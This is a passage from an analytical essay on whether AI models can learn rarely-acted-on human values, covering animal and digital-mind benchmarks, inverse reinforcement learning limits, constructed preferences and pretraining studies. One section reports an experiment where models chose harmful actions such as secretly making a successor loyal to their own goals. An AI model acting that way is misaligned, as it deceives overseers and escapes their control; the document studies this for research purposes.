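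The wording of forecasts seems to have mattered less. Dreksler and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the chance that such a system would exist by certain dates, and the other half for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The second version did not let people answer "never", but there was no significant difference between the two sets of forecasts on a common scale.

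### Language models and animals

Language models have learned from much human writing about animals, so their answers are some evidence of what a model that predicts human behavior might learn. This evidence is indirect because developers also train chat models to behave in particular ways. A chat model's own answers about animals may differ from its predictions of what people think.

The best direct comparison is *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which gave seven models three tests that psychologists had already used with people. Speciesism means giving a being less moral consideration because of its species.

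| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Speciesism Scale, from 1 to 7 (higher is more speciesist) | Average of about 3.6 among 1,122 Americans | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Save a boat carrying people or one carrying dogs or pigs | 224 adults favored people; 249 children did so less | Nearly always saved one person, even over 100 animals |
| Give medicine to a human or a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities | 296 Americans favored the human | All seven were neutral |
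| The same choice, but the chimpanzee has greater mental capacities | The same people still favored the human | Five favored the chimpanzee and two were neutral |

The models' answers showed more concern for animals than people's answers do on some questions and less on others, so no single correction would make them match human opinion. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that mental capacity affects the models' answers more than species does. They also assume that these tests were in the models' training data, which may have affected the answers.

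In another part of the study, 17 models judged 1,003 remarks such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, they classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. A model can evidently recognize a kind of concern without applying it in its own moral judgments. This benchmark has no human scores, so it does not show whether people would condemn more or fewer of the remarks.

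### Tests that give models a choice

Models also behave differently when they have to act. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove simulated tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two units. Each tractor had enough fuel to go around every animal. All nine models avoided rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls.

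One version of the instructions listed morality among the criteria for scoring the team, without defining it or mentioning animals. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over only 0.4% of the animals it met with those instructions, and all of them when the moral criterion was absent. Of the six reasoning models with comparable results, five drove over less than 6% of the animals with the criterion, and all six drove over more than 84% without it.

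The models' behavior raises the same difficulty as the egg data. Each of Terra's two scores accurately describes what it does in one setting, but neither obviously shows how much it really values animals. Varying the fuel needed to avoid the animals gives more information. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when going around them took one unit of fuel and 39% when it took eight. But its score also depended on details with no obvious connection to animals. At the usual fuel level, removing four lines about how the tractor worked lowered its rate from 18% to 3%.

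*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models booked trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided options that harm animals 65% of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst 19%. When the instructions described a travel company that favored experiences good for animals, the models' avoidance rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

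The harmful option was always the closest match to the customer's request, which makes these scores less damning. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they need to know what human travel agents would book. Tourists who express concern about animals often choose harmful attractions anyway, so a model that predicted human bookings perfectly might also score below 65%.

The models tended to avoid an activity more often when animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion about it. They avoided the harmful option 83% of the time in a scenario about swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time in one about a marine park in Orlando. The total amount of discussion about welfare predicted avoidance less well. This evidence is far from conclusive, because it comes from only 13 scenarios and without access to the training data. But it is what we would expect if the models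 had learned how people usually talk about each activity and not a general view about captive animals.

### Language models and digital minds

The evidence about possible digital minds is thinner. *Utility Engineering* (2025) calculates how models trade one good against another, such as the wellbeing of different people. It found that GPT-4o, an older model, valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. Respondents to Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave little priority to protecting AI systems, but the questions were about protections and rights, so the answers can't be used to calculate how people would trade human wellbeing against AI wellbeing.

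*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five newer models in situations where they could help or protect another AI system. In some tasks, they had to design an experiment that might distress another model. When the experiment involved giving that model impossible problems, Claude Opus 4.8 included a way for it to leave in 29% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

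The models added protections 3% of the time when the stated purpose of these experiments was to find out whether another model would cheat, but 43% of the time when the user was just curious to watch it struggle. Cassel and colleagues call this behavior apparent concern, because a model might add protections out of a general aversion to anything that resembles harm. The behavior alone doesn't show the motive, just as it doesn't for donors whose friends are always watching.

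Neither the tractor results nor these experiments include human results from the same tasks, so they can't show whether the models care more or less than people would. For some beings, there is no human behavior to compare with. *MORU*, a set of 201 test scenarios in three languages, includes dilemmas about digital minds and about a researcher who discovers living organisms in the ocean beneath the surface of Jupiter's moon Europa.

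## Situations nobody has faced

Nobody has found life on Europa and had to decide whether to disturb it. A predictor will still assign a probability to each decision people might make, but it has to extrapolate from what they did in other situations. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have proved strict limits on what can be inferred with certainty about people's preferences in one environment from their behavior in another. Their proofs assume that people have definite preferences about new situations, which some philosophers and psychologists doubt.

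### A lever that opens a different room

In this research, an environment has states, actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The reward can depend on the state a person starts in, the action she takes, and the state she ends up in.

Suppose a lever in a woman's house has always opened the library. An observer works out from her choices that pulling it is worth 1 to her. Then a builder rewires the lever so that it opens the cellar instead. Reward functions that give 1, −100 or 1,000 for opening the cellar all fit her past choices equally well, because the lever had never opened the cellar when she made them.

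Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). If two environments have the same states and actions but different transition rules, then under the standard models of choice, any reward function has an alternative that produces exactly the same behavior in the first environment. In the second environment, this alternative can give any average reward to each action that works differently there.

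The two environments need not differ much. Suppose the lever has always opened the library half the time and the cellar the other half. The woman's choices then reveal only the average of the two rewards. Write *l* for the reward when the library opens and *c* for the reward when the cellar opens, so that

0.5*l* + 0.5*c* = 1.

Now suppose wear in the mechanism raises the library's share to 51%. Pulling the lever is now worth 0.51*l* + 0.49*c*, which could be any number. It is −1, for example, if *l* is −99 and *c* is 101. Those rewards average 1 under the old mechanism, so they predict everything she has done so far, but they imply that she will now avoid the lever. The proof generalizes this calculation. The old and new averages give two equations for the rewards, and some set of rewards satisfies both as long as the two sets of probabilities differ.

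This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if two reward functions produce the same noisy choices in an environment, they also rank every way of behaving in that environment in the same order. But if the transition rule or the discount rate changes at all, two functions that fitted the old behavior equally well can rank ways of behaving in almost opposite orders.

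Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way. In a slightly altered version of his example, the two reward functions are:

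| Where the agent lands | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Up and right | 1 | 5 |
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down and right | 1 | −1 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up and left | −1 | −5 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Down and left | −1 | 1 |

Under both functions, trying to step right is worth 1 on average, trying to step left is worth −1, and trying to step up or down is worth 0, so an agent behaves the same way with either one. But if the grid stops being slippery and every step goes where the agent intends, an agent with the first function goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

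### Ruling out strange rewards

Few people would believe that the woman's rewards are −99 and 101. Suppose the observer knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10. Since *l* and *c* average 1, they can differ by at most 18, so pulling the worn lever must be worth between 0.82 and 1.18. With this limit on the rewards, a small change in the mechanism changes the answer only slightly.

A large change still leaves the observer with a wide range of possible values. If the lever starts to open the cellar every time, pulling it could be worth anything from −8 to 10. If it had never opened the cellar before, the range would be −10 to 10, the same range the observer started with. Limits on the rewards therefore help most when the new situation is similar to old ones.

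The proof also relies on the reward depending on what an action leads to. Many researchers use simpler reward functions that depend only on the current state and the action, and Skalse and colleagues note that this particular ambiguity then disappears. If pulling the lever was worth 1 under the old mechanism, it is worth 1 under any mechanism.

But Skalse and Abate caution that such a restriction helps only if the person's true reward function satisfies it. A woman who pulls the lever to get a book cares which room opens. An observer could more sensibly assume instead that she values being in particular rooms, but still couldn't learn from her choices how much she values a room she has never been able to enter.

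### Watching people in several environments

A better remedy is to observe the same person in different environments. Suppose the woman spends a summer in a house where the lever opens the library 80% of the time, and her choices there show that pulling it is worth 1.6. This gives a second equation, 0.8*l* + 0.2*c* = 1.6. Together with the first, it implies that *l* is 2 and *c* is 0. The observer can now calculate what the lever would be worth to her at any other odds of opening the two rooms.

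*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proved that an observer who can choose any transition rules needs only a small number of experiments to learn a reward function as fully as theory allows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) found that two environments are typically enough.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when behavior in two environments is enough to recover a reward function that depends on the state and the action. Behavior in one environment leaves one number undetermined for each state, because the observer can assume any long-run value for being in that state and adjust the rewards to fit. With ten states and three actions, two environments leave 20 unknown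 numbers, and comparing behavior across them gives 30 equations. The observer can recover the reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, if and only if 19 of the equations are independent. The constant doesn't affect anyone's choices.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a more efficient version of this approach in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first observes an expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward function. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that transferred equally well.

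This approach suits a robotics laboratory, which can change the friction of a table or the weight of an object, but it is harder to apply to human values. People in different countries and centuries have lived in very different environments, but the proofs assume that the reward function stays the same across them. A medieval farmer and a modern programmer probably value different things. Villin and colleagues also note that demonstrations in an environment, however many, can't reveal the reward for a state nobody can reach there. This limit applies to situations involving life on Europa or a copy of a human mind, which no available environment contains.

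Some values stay hidden no matter how many environments an observer tries. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any part of the world that changes independently of what people do, such as the weather. A farmer may love sunny days, but if he can't affect the weather, every plan gives him the same amount of sunshine, so an extra reward for sunshine changes none of his choices. Larson's model of nature that nobody can affect has the same structure. The farmer's love of sunshine would matter if an AI could control the weather, but the AI couldn't learn from his past choices how much sunshine he wants.

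### How much the old cases can settle

Past behavior can narrow down what someone will do in a new situation, even if it doesn't settle the question. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives formulas for this and applies them to an AI that chooses between two treatments. 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure. Treatment A always works for those patients, and treatment B works for half of them. Then everyone starts taking a second drug that gives them this blood pressure.

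An observer wants to predict which treatment the AI will now choose, but doesn't know how well the AI expects each treatment to work for the other 60% of patients once they take the drug. The AI may expect treatment A to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment B for anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the AI could choose either.

If 90% of patients had had that blood pressure from the start, the ranges would be 90–100% for A and 45–55% for B, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A. If no patient had ever had it, both ranges would be 0–100%. In this example, the observer doesn't know what the AI believes, but unknown values limit predictions in the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* therefore supports some confidence about partly familiar situations, but none about completely new ones unless the observer makes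 further assumptions.

### Moral views that agree until the stakes change

All these results assume that the person has a definite reward function, even if nobody can find out what it is. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that people have one.

Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy". Her parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain is not. The millionaire has both life satisfaction and frequent positive emotions, and the prisoner has neither, so the examples don't show her which one "happy" means. This usually doesn't matter, because the two tend to go together. But Scandinavian countries rank happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives, while Latin American countries rank happiest when surveys ask about positive emotions.

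Suppose Finland scores 8 for satisfaction and 5 for positive emotion, and Costa Rica scores 6 and 8. Someone whose idea of happiness is 80% satisfaction and 20% positive emotion gives Finland 7.4 and Costa Rica 6.4. Someone with the opposite weights gives Finland 5.6 and Costa Rica 7.6. They disagree about which country is happier, but both would rank the two countries far above North Korea. Alexander suggests that two such people might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that they mean different things by it.

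He thinks the same is true of morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules mostly agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. They disagree about extreme cases, such as whether it would be good to fill the universe with rats on heroin. New technology can turn extreme cases into practical ones. If creating people became easy, a utilitarian would have to decide whether to create as many happy people as possible or to prevent suffering by creating nobody.

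Alexander says the conflict also exists within individuals. His own moral intuitions follow several theories at once, and he finds the extreme conclusions of each one repellent. A reader objected that someone with no underlying moral view would be indifferent to these extremes, not disgusted by them. Another replied that people form moral judgments by reflecting on their immediate reactions, so a person can react strongly to two options and still have no considered judgment between them. That reply seems right, and it means a predictor might learn both reactions accurately and still be unable to determine which option the person prefers.

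The essay exaggerates how much people agree about ordinary cases. They already disagree about eating meat and abortion. Many new situations are also easier to judge than Alexander's examples. Nobody has dealt with an asteroid on course for a major city, but almost everyone would want to save the people who live there, for familiar reasons.

### Whether values extend to new situations

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, has compared human values to machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. He suspects that people's values make sense only in a small range of possible situations, and that outside it people give more or less random answers. If so, an AI that copied those answers accurately would be copying noise.

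One objection is that people would be indifferent between two completely alien situations. Another is that whatever someone's values imply is what she values, however odd it looks. Dai replied that some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child seems more truly hers than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain, and a value produced by random extrapolation seems more like the second kind. He also came to think that people apply their values to simplified mental models of the world. In a sufficiently alien situation, they may be unable to form such a model, and so unable to evaluate the situation.

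Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic. He agreed that quick intuitive judgments would probably be very wrong in unfamiliar environments. But explicit reasoning, he argued, helps people notice when an intuition is misleading them, and it has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Dai answered that explicit reasoning might eventually reach good conclusions but is often wrong in the meantime, and that persuasive bad arguments can mislead people who rely on it.

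Shah's point is strongest for factual questions, because an engineer who reasons badly about a bridge may find out when it falls down, while someone who reasons badly about whether a digital mind matters may never find out. Still, people do reach moral conclusions that their intuitions didn't supply, so their values may extend beyond their experience. Neither Dai nor Shah offered measurements, and it is unclear how wide a range of situations people have sensible values for.

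### Preferences that people construct when asked

Psychologists have evidence that people sometimes form preferences while answering questions about them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which two ways of asking should have given the same ranking of options but didn't. For example, a man might choose an 80% chance of winning $10 over a 10% chance of winning $80, yet ask for more money to sell the second bet than the first. If he already had a fixed value for each bet, he would rank them the same way both times. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the ranking depends on how people are asked.

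In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people have values on a topic before a researcher asks about it. He described two extremes. At one, people already have a precise value for every question, and a good survey only has to record it. At the other, people have only a few basic values, such as fairness and avoiding pain, and must work out what these imply for each new question. The first is more plausible for familiar choices, such as what to have for breakfast, and the second for choices about digital minds.

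This evidence supports Hausman's complaint that people invent their answers to surveys about nature. But a constructed answer isn't necessarily arbitrary. A judge deciding whether an old trespass law applies to drones must construct an answer, yet the purpose of the law rules some answers out. Likewise, a woman who has never thought about digital minds may quickly conclude that torturing one for fun would be wrong if it could suffer, but she may have no idea whether a thousand identical copies of a mind should count as one person or a thousand.

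A model that had learned her basic values could use them to predict her view on torture. Those values may not settle the question about copies, in which case her answer would depend on how someone asked it.

### Kripke's puzzle

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a more radical version of the problem in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the same result as addition if both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she had done before fits both rules, but under quus the correct answer to this one is 5.

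In the results about reward functions, the observer sees only behavior, whereas Kripke's skeptic can know everything about the woman's past, including her thoughts. Her thoughts still don't establish what she meant, because she never considered this particular sum and the skeptic can reinterpret any general instruction she gave herself, such as "count on from the first number". Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't establish it either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so her disposition shows what she will answer but not whether the answer is correct. By the same reasoning, a man who says that cruelty is wrong might mean cruelty to anything except a digital mind.

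Kripke's puzzle would undermine arithmetic as much as ethics, and almost everybody is sure that 68 + 57 is 125, so the puzzle is weak evidence of a special problem with values. But Kripke's response to it suggests one. He argued that people treat someone as meaning addition when her answers agree with her community's. This test works for sums, which people nearly always agree about, but much less well for questions about digital minds, because people disagree about those and have no established way to resolve the disagreement.

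A trained predictor will still end up with one of the rules that fit its data, and which one depends on how it learns.

### Preferences about how to decide

Someone with no settled view on a question may still have a view about how to settle it. She might want to think it over or hear from the people it affects. She might also want an AI to avoid situations she can't evaluate. Some alignment researchers argue that an AI could learn preferences like these. It would then have a reason not to act on whatever a model of her outputs about very strange situations.

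These preferences do show up in behavior. Many people sign a document that lets a relative make medical decisions for them if they become unconscious, since they can't foresee every illness. People who draft constitutions include procedures for amending them.

However, an AI can't always stay within familiar situations. The future will differ from the past whatever it does, especially if AI systems are inventing new technologies. It may also be unclear which procedures people would prefer for working out their views. A woman's view of digital minds might shift one way after a month of private reflection and the other way after a month of public debate, and nothing she has done may show which method she would trust more. Even so, it would be useful to predict correctly that she wants a say in the matter, even if the prediction of her view were wrong.

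### Missing a value, or correctly finding none

A predictor that gives 50% to each of two answers may not have learned what someone values, or its prediction may be accurate because she has no settled view. Its prediction loss on a single question doesn't distinguish these cases.

Suppose a survey asks many people whether a company may switch off a digital mind that wants to keep running, and half say yes. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of saying yes has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A researcher then asks each person the same question in different words. The table shows how well an ideal predictor could do on the second answer if it knew the first answer and both wordings.

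| What determines the answers | Lowest possible loss on the second answer | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a firm view | Almost 0 | People have settled views, and the 50% prediction missed them |
| The wording decides every answer | Almost 0 | The survey has found no settled view, although the answers are predictable |
| Each person picks at random each time | 0.69 nats | The survey has found no settled view, and 50% is the best prediction |

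Training a model to predict people's answers rewards it for learning how a question's wording changes those answers, but not for recognizing that people have no settled view. A developer who looked only at the average loss might conclude that the model had learned what people value. To check, she would have to compare its predictions for the same person across equivalent wordings.

This test can be wrong in both directions. People may answer consistently because of a stable warm glow, as could have happened in the Alaska survey, or inconsistently only because they haven't thought about the question yet. Suppose a woman's answers vary at first, but she reaches the same conclusion whether she reflects alone, reads opposing arguments or talks to friends. Her basic values probably did contain an answer, and a predictor that reported none would have been wrong. If each method leads her to a different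 conclusion, the predictor should report that she has no settled view, even if it could predict exactly what she would say after each one.

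## What people write about concerns they seldom act on

Language models learn mostly from writing, and people write a great deal about concerns that rarely affect their choices. A man who has never made a decision that affects the year 2400 may still have read novels set in it and argued online about what he owes his descendants. Such writing is the strongest reason to think a model could learn values people seldom act on.

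### Writing as behavior

For a model that predicts text, the relevant behavior is writing, so the evidence of a value includes every sentence that someone would have written differently without it. The Book of Deuteronomy forbids farmers to muzzle an ox while it treads grain. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, published in 1818, is largely about what a man owes to a creature he has made, a question nobody had yet had to decide.

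A single word can also provide more evidence of a concern than a purchase. Suppose many essays contain the phrase "We have no right to leave our descendants a", and the next word is "ruined" 30% of the time. A predictor that has learned about this concern assigns "ruined" a probability of 30%, and one that hasn't assigns it 3%. If we group all other words into one alternative, the gain formula gives 0.3 ln(0.3/0.03) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.97), or about 0.46 nats. That is 23 times the gain from the choice between two garden tables, and the concern probably affects other words in the essay too.

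Writing can also distinguish people whose purchases look the same. The three women who bought identical bread and coffee differed in how much they would give up to save a forest. If one of them writes to a newspaper that she would gladly pay $40 to save it, and means it, her letter distinguishes her from the woman who doesn't care.

One experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that fiction can teach a model about concerns that no character mentions. The language model Kimi-K2.6 trained on 4,000 stories about people who gave good advice on spreadsheets and never complained, but whose body language hinted that they disliked this work and preferred comforting people. When the model then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, it chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories that hinted at the opposite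 preference. The experiment measured the model's own choices, not its predictions about people.

### The case that text teaches values

An undated forum post, *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, makes the case in Wentworth's terms. Its author is almost certain that a model trained to predict the whole internet accurately will learn concepts such as honor, kindness and curiosity, because people's dealings with each other depend on these values and their conversations are often about them, explicitly or implicitly. The author struggles to imagine a simpler set of concepts that would predict so much of what people write. "Betrayal", "autonomy" and "fairness" therefore seem to be natural concepts, like "trees", for a model that has to predict humans. Fairness is vague, but the model would learn it about as vaguely as people do.

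This argument depends on frequency. The author considers the worry that a model might learn "pretend to be honorable while amassing power" instead of honor, and replies that the pretense is much less frequent in the data. By the same reasoning, training should favor values that appear often in the data over those that appear rarely. People often write about betrayal, but seldom about whether someone born in 2400 matters as much as someone alive today. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect a model to understand betrayal, and weaker reason to expect it to know how much people care about those born in 2400.

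In April 2026 the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, published a broader version of Wentworth's argument in an essay titled *Alignment By Default?*. The essay's main claim is that norms run all through language, so a model absorbs them during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse implies that there was a standard to meet. Even a Reddit post declaring that "taxes are dumb" adds evidence about norms, because millions of such posts show what people approve of and how others react. Post-training, when developers turn the model into an assistant, then mostly selects among tendencies it already has.

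As evidence, the essay cites a March 2026 study of thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players could reciprocate or retaliate, models with only pretraining predicted people better than their post-trained versions did, by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. Post-trained models did better on single-round games. The multi-round result suggests that pretraining captures much of how people actually treat each other, at least when it comes to cooperation and revenge.

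The essay acknowledges that the result depends on what the training text contains, and that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not necessarily a saint. It argues that a model with this range has still learned the norms that post-training needs to work with. It says models inherit "all of us", not only the best of us. That seems right, but it means they also inherit people's neglect of hens and of the distant future. The essay's examples are mostly about honesty, helpfulness and cutting corners, which people write about constantly.

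### What people say and what they value

Predicting writing requires a model of what people say, which may differ from what they value. Byrnes based his objection to *Alignment By Default* on a similar distinction, between "human values" as people use the term and what an ideal philosopher would conclude. The everyday usage is in the training text, so a developer could try saying "human values" to the model and seeing which neurons respond, although Byrnes doubted this would work. But he did not want to live with an AI that pursued "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the term, because he expected it to do little to make the world better.

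Text contains the arguments of real philosophers, who disagree with each other, but not the ideal philosopher's conclusions. Training a model to predict text rewards it for continuing each philosopher's arguments convincingly. A model that can complete both Stern's case for a low discount rate and Nordhaus's reply has learned the debate, but it could do this equally well whichever of them was right about how much weight to give people living in 2226.

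Byrnes also described how a few examples can pick out a concept. If someone who doesn't speak your language points to two power outlets, you assume he means power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver". Wentworth hoped that a few examples of what people want would pick out human values in the same way.

Another reader of his post objected that they might instead pick out a concept of what people say about values. An extremely good predictor would probably have such a concept, or several for different groups of people. If developers train a second system on what people say they want, one of these concepts will probably fit the data better than the concept of what people value.

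For example, suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers about what people want, and 50 of them exaggerate a concern. A system that models what people say can match all 1,000 answers, while one that models what they value matches only 950, so training would favor the first. The 50 answers might well be about values people seldom act on, since people can exaggerate a concern with little consequence if they never have to act on it.

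Wentworth basically agreed. He wrote that this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if natural abstractions exist, and why he put its chance of success at 10–20%. The reader suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say from the model, since those might be easier to find than the concept of what people value, but didn't expect this to work either.

Writing can still be useful evidence despite this objection, because people write for different audiences. A man may praise a fund for future generations under his own name and mock it on an anonymous forum. To predict both posts, a model has to learn how his audience affects what he writes, and the difference between them is some evidence of what he really thinks. But people also exaggerate when they are anonymous, sometimes by sounding more cynical than they are. And if neither he nor anyone like him ever has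 to give something up for people in 2400, his posts may never show how much he would give.

### Experiments on common values

There is good evidence that pretraining teaches models about familiar moral ideas. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how seven pretrained models and their post-trained versions represent five moral categories that psychologists use: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, they gave the models about 200 short scenarios and compared the models' average internal activity with their average activity on other scenarios. The difference between the two averages defines a direction in the model's internal activity. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with that category scored higher along this direction than material about ordinary social conventions.

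In the pretrained models, all 35 combinations of model and category showed a significant difference, though some differences were small. Yu and colleagues report only that the labeled posts outscored the comparison material more than 55% of the time in every case, where chance would give 50%. But when the researchers pushed a model's activity along one of the directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily the expected way in 68 of 70 cases, counting both versions of each model.

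People write about all five categories every day, so this experiment doesn't test seldom-expressed values. A direction for "care" also doesn't show whom people care for, so a model could have a very clear one and still be badly wrong about how much people care about octopuses.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) obtained moral judgments from four pretrained models without using human labels. Their algorithm tried different true-or-false labels for claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." It kept labels that didn't contradict each other and that the model could easily predict from one another. For every model, the labels agreed with people's judgments on at least 81% of a sample of 2,024 everyday claims.

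The method did best on commonsense morality, reaching 96% with one model. It did worst on utilitarian questions, at 60–82% with the three models for which the paper gives figures. Even those questions were about ordinary life, such as whether a game of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if it makes a little brother giggle or if it tires him out for his nap. Alizadeh and colleagues note that the method seems to work only for concepts that are already salient to the model, so it may do badly on values that people seldom write about.

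Alizadeh and colleagues also tested claims about human rights, covering 8,094 combinations of a right and a group of people. The models made fewer errors on claims that poor people *should* have the right to own property than on claims that they *do* have it. The researchers suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations. When people rarely act on a concern, their aspirations may be most of what a model can learn about it, but aspirations don't show how much anyone would sacrifice for it.

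### Stated values and choices

If a model learns mainly what people say, its statements about values may not predict its choices well. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten post-trained models a standard values questionnaire and a large set of dilemmas based on 3,000 Reddit posts. They scored each model on ten values, such as security and benevolence, once from its questionnaire answers and once from its choices. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests.

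Models and people differed much more in how varied their choices were. The correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's, so a model can match the average person while showing almost none of the variety among individuals. These were the models' own choices, though, and a model might predict a particular person's choices better if it knew something about that person.

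*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between stated values and behavior across 4,941 scenarios, and the gap persisted when models reasoned explicitly before responding. Checking and rewriting the final dialogue reduced the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. Huang and colleagues' dilemmas were about jobs, money, family and everyday ethics, so neither study provides much evidence about concern for the distant future.

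### How later training narrows a model's views

Developers can also damage what a model has learned about minority views. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models toward one side of everyday cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at answering from the opposing side when instructed to, and mostly could no longer recognize which answer that side would give. In Llama-3.1, both abilities fell to near zero, but a little training in recognizing each side's answers raised them to over 90% on new questions, and the model largely kept its trained preference.

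In theory, training on human feedback can almost eliminate a view even if answers expressing it receive only slightly less reward. If answers expressing one view receive Δ less reward than answers expressing another, ideal training divides the odds of the less rewarded view by e^(βΔ), where β is larger when training can move the model further from its starting point. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question express concern for people in 2400, and these answers receive 0.1 less reward than the rest. Their share falls to 14% at β = 10 and to 0.3% at β = 50.

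Dierking and colleagues tested only common cultural values, which the models had already learned well at the start. A rare concern might be harder to restore, because the model may never have learned it well.

### Experiments on less familiar subjects

People wrote about powerful AI systems long before there were any to observe, so the subject is a useful test of whether writing can make up for missing behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the writing about AI in the training text. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to the model's goals.

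| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, but much of their effect survived post-training. When the instructions also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about good behavior chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

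So writing can strongly affect what a model does in situations that hardly anyone has faced. But the writing doesn't have to be accurate to have this effect. It doesn't even have to come from people, since other language models wrote the added documents. If people's essays about the year 2400 exaggerate how much they care about it, a model could learn the exaggeration just as easily. The experiment tests how models predict an AI will behave, so it bears on human values only by analogy.

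A model may also lose what it learns from documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that a model trained on documents promoting compassion for animals scored much higher on compassion than one trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training for helpfulness causes more of this kind of loss than training on code.

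One experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closest of all these to testing concern for future generations. GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 stories in which one character argued either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. Objects in each story, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, hinted at where that character had studied. Each of three sets of stories included both positions but paired them with universities differently.

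| Stories | Free-form answers that favored future generations | Choices of a future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite universities for future generations | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite universities for people alive today | 21.1% | 44.8% |

In the free-form answers, support for future generations doubled when characters from elite universities argued for it. The paper's explanation is that the assistant takes on traits from characters who resemble it, and that GPT-4.1 represents its assistant as resembling such people. The characters' prestige might instead have made their arguments more influential, although earlier research found that a source's credibility had little effect on models' beliefs.

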